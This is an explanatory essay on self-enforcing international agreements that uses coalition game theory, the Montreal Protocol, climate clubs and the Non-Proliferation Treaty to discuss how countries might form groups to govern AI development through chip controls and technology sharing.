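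The group need not disappear completely. If only three members remain and one of them leaves, the other two would get 6.5 each by carrying on, less than the 7.6 they get without an agreement, so they would stop too. The country that left would then get at most 8.0, less than the 8.5 it gets by staying. These three countries are a sufficient coalition, but they supply only 15.

The twelve could try to copy this by agreeing that the deal lapses unless everyone joins. A country that left would then get at most 8.0 instead of 20.0, so staying would be much better. But the threat is hard to believe, because if one country left anyway, the other eleven would each get 15.0 by keeping the deal and only about 7.6 by letting it lapse.

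No world government can force countries to keep an environmental treaty, so the treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members don't gain by leaving. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models and found in both that such treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

In one of the models, countries meet repeatedly, which gives them more ways to punish a free-rider. If a member of the twelve stops paying, it gains 4.6 in the first year. If the others then stop for good, it loses 7.8 in every later year, so any reasonably patient government would keep paying. But the other eleven would each lose 7.4 a year by punishing it, so they would be tempted to forgive it and start again. Barrett's model excludes punishments that countries would rather renegotiate than carry out.

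The laboratory inspections have a similar problem. Without the large country, the twelve small ones carry out 5 inspections each, or 60 in total. If all twelve acted together, they would carry out 720. But no group of more than three is stable, and one group of three raises the total to only 90.

In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change* (2009), Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, doubted that a single global policy could create enough trust. She instead recommended that cities, regions and countries try their own measures, monitor the results and learn from one another.

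In the inspection example, if the twelve countries formed four separate groups of three, each country would carry out 15 inspections, for a total of 180. That is three times as many as without any agreement, but a quarter of what the twelve could carry out together. No country would gain by leaving its group.

Small groups also work better for some problems than for others. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* concludes that splitting the UN's climate talks into smaller groups would not help, but that limiting them to the twenty or so largest emitters would, even if those countries ended up with two or three competing treaties. For a weakest-link safeguard, no number of careful groups can make up for one careless country outside them.

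### Making it worthwhile to stay

A group can hold together better if its members get something that outsiders don't. In the warning fund, a private benefit worth slightly more than 4.6 to each member would be enough to keep all twelve in. The benefit might be early access to warnings, technical help or easier trade with the other members. A penalty of the same size on outsiders would also work.

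In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed "climate clubs", whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his model, agreements without penalties achieved almost nothing, but a small tariff could sustain a large club. A higher carbon price made free-riding more attractive and so required a larger tariff.

Trade penalties work best once a group is large. Suppose all twelve countries in the warning fund trade with one another, and members refuse to trade with outsiders. Each side loses 0.6 for every trading relationship that is broken.

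| | Tenth country to join | Eleventh country to join |
|---|---|---|
| Trade it regains with members | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Trade it loses with outsiders | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Benefit of free-riding that it gives up | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Overall result of joining | −0.3 | +0.9 |

The tenth country stays out, but if ten did join, the eleventh and twelfth would follow. A minimum participation rule can solve this problem by letting the agreement take effect only once ten countries have ratified it, so that none of them has to pay or give up trade while the group is too small.

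But such a rule gives power to the last country needed. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, could take effect only once industrial countries responsible for 55 percent of the group's 1990 emissions had joined. After the United States refused to join, the treaty could not reach that threshold without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, after the European Union agreed to support Russian entry into the World Trade Organization.

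Trade penalties are also costly for the countries that impose them. Barrett (2008) warned in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy. An importer may not want to pay more for steel to punish another country's climate policy, and the other country may retaliate.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of a group of countries solving these problems is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 scientists warned that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. CFCs damage the ozone layer wherever they are released, so its protection depends on how much all countries together cut their emissions.

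The first version of the treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later versions required them to stop almost completely. The treaty used several methods to keep countries from leaving.

| Rule | What it required | How it discouraged free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum participation | Eleven ratifications, covering two-thirds of world consumption | Early members knew that most large users would be bound too |
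| Trade restrictions | No trade in CFCs with outsiders, and later no imports of certain products that contained them | Outsiders lost customers and suppliers |
| More time | Ten extra years for developing countries | Poorer countries could wait for cheaper substitutes |
| Payments | A fund, agreed in 1990, to cover developing countries' extra costs | Joining cost them little |

Members had good reason to enforce the trade rules. A manufacturer that had switched to a more expensive substitute didn't want to compete with foreign companies that still used CFCs. The ban also kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty, a problem known as leakage.

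South Korea had been expanding its production of CFCs, but it also exported cars and electronics to members of the treaty, and it joined in 1992. The fund helped bring in China and India, which might otherwise have supplied CFCs to much of the developing world. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million available if both countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

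Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, puts the fall in emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals under the Montreal Protocol at more than 95 percent. *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026), by the environmental group IGSD, reports that the world has almost completely phased out nearly 100 of these and related gases. Many of them also trap heat, and IGSD estimates that the phase-outs will avoid 2.5°C of warming by 2100, about a third of it by protecting plants from radiation so that they can keep absorbing carbon dioxide. The treaty is also credited with preventing hundreds of millions of cases of skin cancer, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

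CFCs were an easier problem than most. A few companies made most of them, substitutes soon became available, and the restricted products were a small part of world trade. The Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* describes a complete ban on trade with non-members as impractical for future agreements. Almost every product causes some carbon emissions, so a similar ban in a climate treaty would affect nearly all trade.

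### How much was due to American leadership?

The United States accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s and had an enormous stake in protecting the ozone layer. Barrett's book *Environment and Statecraft* gives figures from a 1988 US Environmental Protection Agency analysis.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All members carry out the treaty | About 3.6 trillion dollars | 21 billion dollars |
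| Only the United States carries it out | About 1.4 trillion dollars | 21 billion dollars |

The group was privileged in Olson's sense, because acting alone would have brought the United States benefits worth about 65 times the cost. The analysis gave future generations of Americans a lot of weight, but even a tenth of the estimated benefit would have more than covered the cost.

The Montreal Protocol was worth another 2.2 trillion dollars to the United States because other countries also made cuts. This helps explain why, in Sunstein's account, the American government pushed so hard for an agreement. American companies also led the search for substitutes. Sunstein concludes that American decisions, based largely on American costs and benefits, explain both the protocol's success and Kyoto's much weaker results.

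This is probably the best evidence for Nye's argument, but the United States didn't do everything. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted CFCs in spray cans early on. In 1990 the American government at first opposed giving new money to the fund for developing countries, but changed its position under pressure from other governments and American industry. A study by Murdoch and Sandler, which Sunstein cites, found that many countries had cut their emissions voluntarily, so the treaty didn't cause all the cuts that followed it.

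The treaty has also worked without American leadership at times. In 2016 its members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but contribute to global warming. The United States helped negotiate the Kigali amendment but did not ratify it until 2022. Enough other countries had ratified it for it to take effect in January 2019. This supports Keohane's claim that an institution is easier to maintain than to create, although the members could reasonably expect the United States to join eventually.

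Cooperation can also follow leadership by one country. Verdier describes how the United States first acted alone against foreign bribery and tax evasion, which later led to international agreements on both. A leader may be most useful for starting a group, even if the group can later continue without the leader.

### What could an AI group offer its members?

The lower risk of an AI disaster would benefit everyone, but countries could limit several other benefits to members of a group.

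- **Chips:** Companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan dominate the production of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Their governments could restrict exports to countries that don't follow common safety rules.
- **Models:** Developers could give members earlier or cheaper access to their best models, and more help with using them safely. This is a weak incentive where a free open-weight model is nearly as good.
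- **Markets:** Members could refuse to buy AI products from developers that don't follow the rules. The European Union could do this without the United States, though its own companies might lose useful tools.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whether countries regulate civilian AI properly. Members could stop selling AI chips to uncertified countries and ban imports of goods that those countries had made with AI. The chip restrictions resemble the Montreal Protocol, because they apply to a specialised product from a few suppliers. The import ban would be more like a ban on goods that cause carbon emissions, since companies may soon use AI to make almost everything.

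Exclusion also gives outsiders a reason to build their own chips and models. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from a body based in China, argues that technology controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. China has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and controls can slow a country down without stopping it. The objection is still serious, because each domestic substitute makes membership less valuable. If membership is worth 6 a year and an outsider learns to replace half of that, the remaining 3 would not be enough to keep a country in the warning group.

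### Trading technology for restraint

A leading country could offer some of its technology in return for restraint, instead of withholding it. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a race between two countries to develop an AI system that would transform the world. Research also has smaller benefits along the way, and new systems can cause accidents that harm both countries. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous kind of research.

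Paying the laggard in cash to stop racing can fail. If the laggard gets all the money at once, it can keep the money and go on racing. If the leader pays every year, it can stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep it.

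Whether this works depends on the gap between the two countries. When winning brings a great advantage and the smaller discoveries are also valuable, the gap must be moderate. A laggard that is far behind can't threaten the leader enough to get a deal, and one that is almost level may prefer to try to win. Stafford and Trager also find that some deals can survive without perfect monitoring.

A deal could reduce accidents because the leader would share technology it has already tested. The laggard then wouldn't have to repeat the leader's mistakes, and both countries would spend less on duplicate research. However, if the laggard later breaks the agreement, the shared technology could make it more dangerous.

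The closest precedent is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return got help with civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA provides some of this help and inspects nuclear sites. About 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so.

The treaty does not account for all of that difference. Many countries relied on American protection, and others may never have wanted nuclear weapons. Help with civilian nuclear programs can also spread dangerous knowledge and equipment. India, which never joined the treaty, used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied research reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974.

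Applying the model to AI is difficult because nobody has a good measure of the gap between two countries' research. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share everything it had discovered up to a certain date, or release particular discoveries on a schedule. Separating dangerous research from the rest would be harder, because the same advance might help a hospital develop drugs and a military laboratory build a more powerful AI agent.

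### With or without the United States and China

The most ambitious AI proposals include both the United States and China. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, proposed that the two countries lead a coalition to limit the computing power that developers use to train AI. The World Internet Conference wants a framework centred on the United Nations. A group that includes both countries could regulate most of the leading developers, but either could block the group or make it ineffective.

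Brookings' *Global economic governance* (2026) recommends that willing countries go ahead in smaller groups when the major powers can't agree, and gives AI as one possible subject. It suggests middle and small powers could form a "third pole" in support of common rules, in the hope that larger groups might follow. This approach is close to what Ostrom recommended and would suit incident warnings, safety research and emergency contacts, which are useful even if some countries stay out.

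The harder case is a rule that leaves out one of the most important developers. Suppose five leading developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of causing a serious accident, and a common rule reduces this to 0.2 percent for each developer that follows it.

| Who follows the rule | Chance of at least one serious accident per year |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.6% |
| Four of the five | 2.8% |
| All five | 1.0% |

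An incomplete group is still much better than none in this example. That could change if the fifth developer attracts the others' customers and researchers, or becomes more reckless because it sees a chance to win. Its risk would have to rise from 2 percent to almost 9 percent before the rule did more harm than good. But if the danger comes mainly from the most capable model, and the fifth developer is building it, precautions by the other four may hardly help.

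A group without the United States would have some influence over American developers. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in theory make exports depend on safety rules. However, ASML's machines contain American technology, and both governments rely on the United States for defence, so using this power against it would be a large risk for them.
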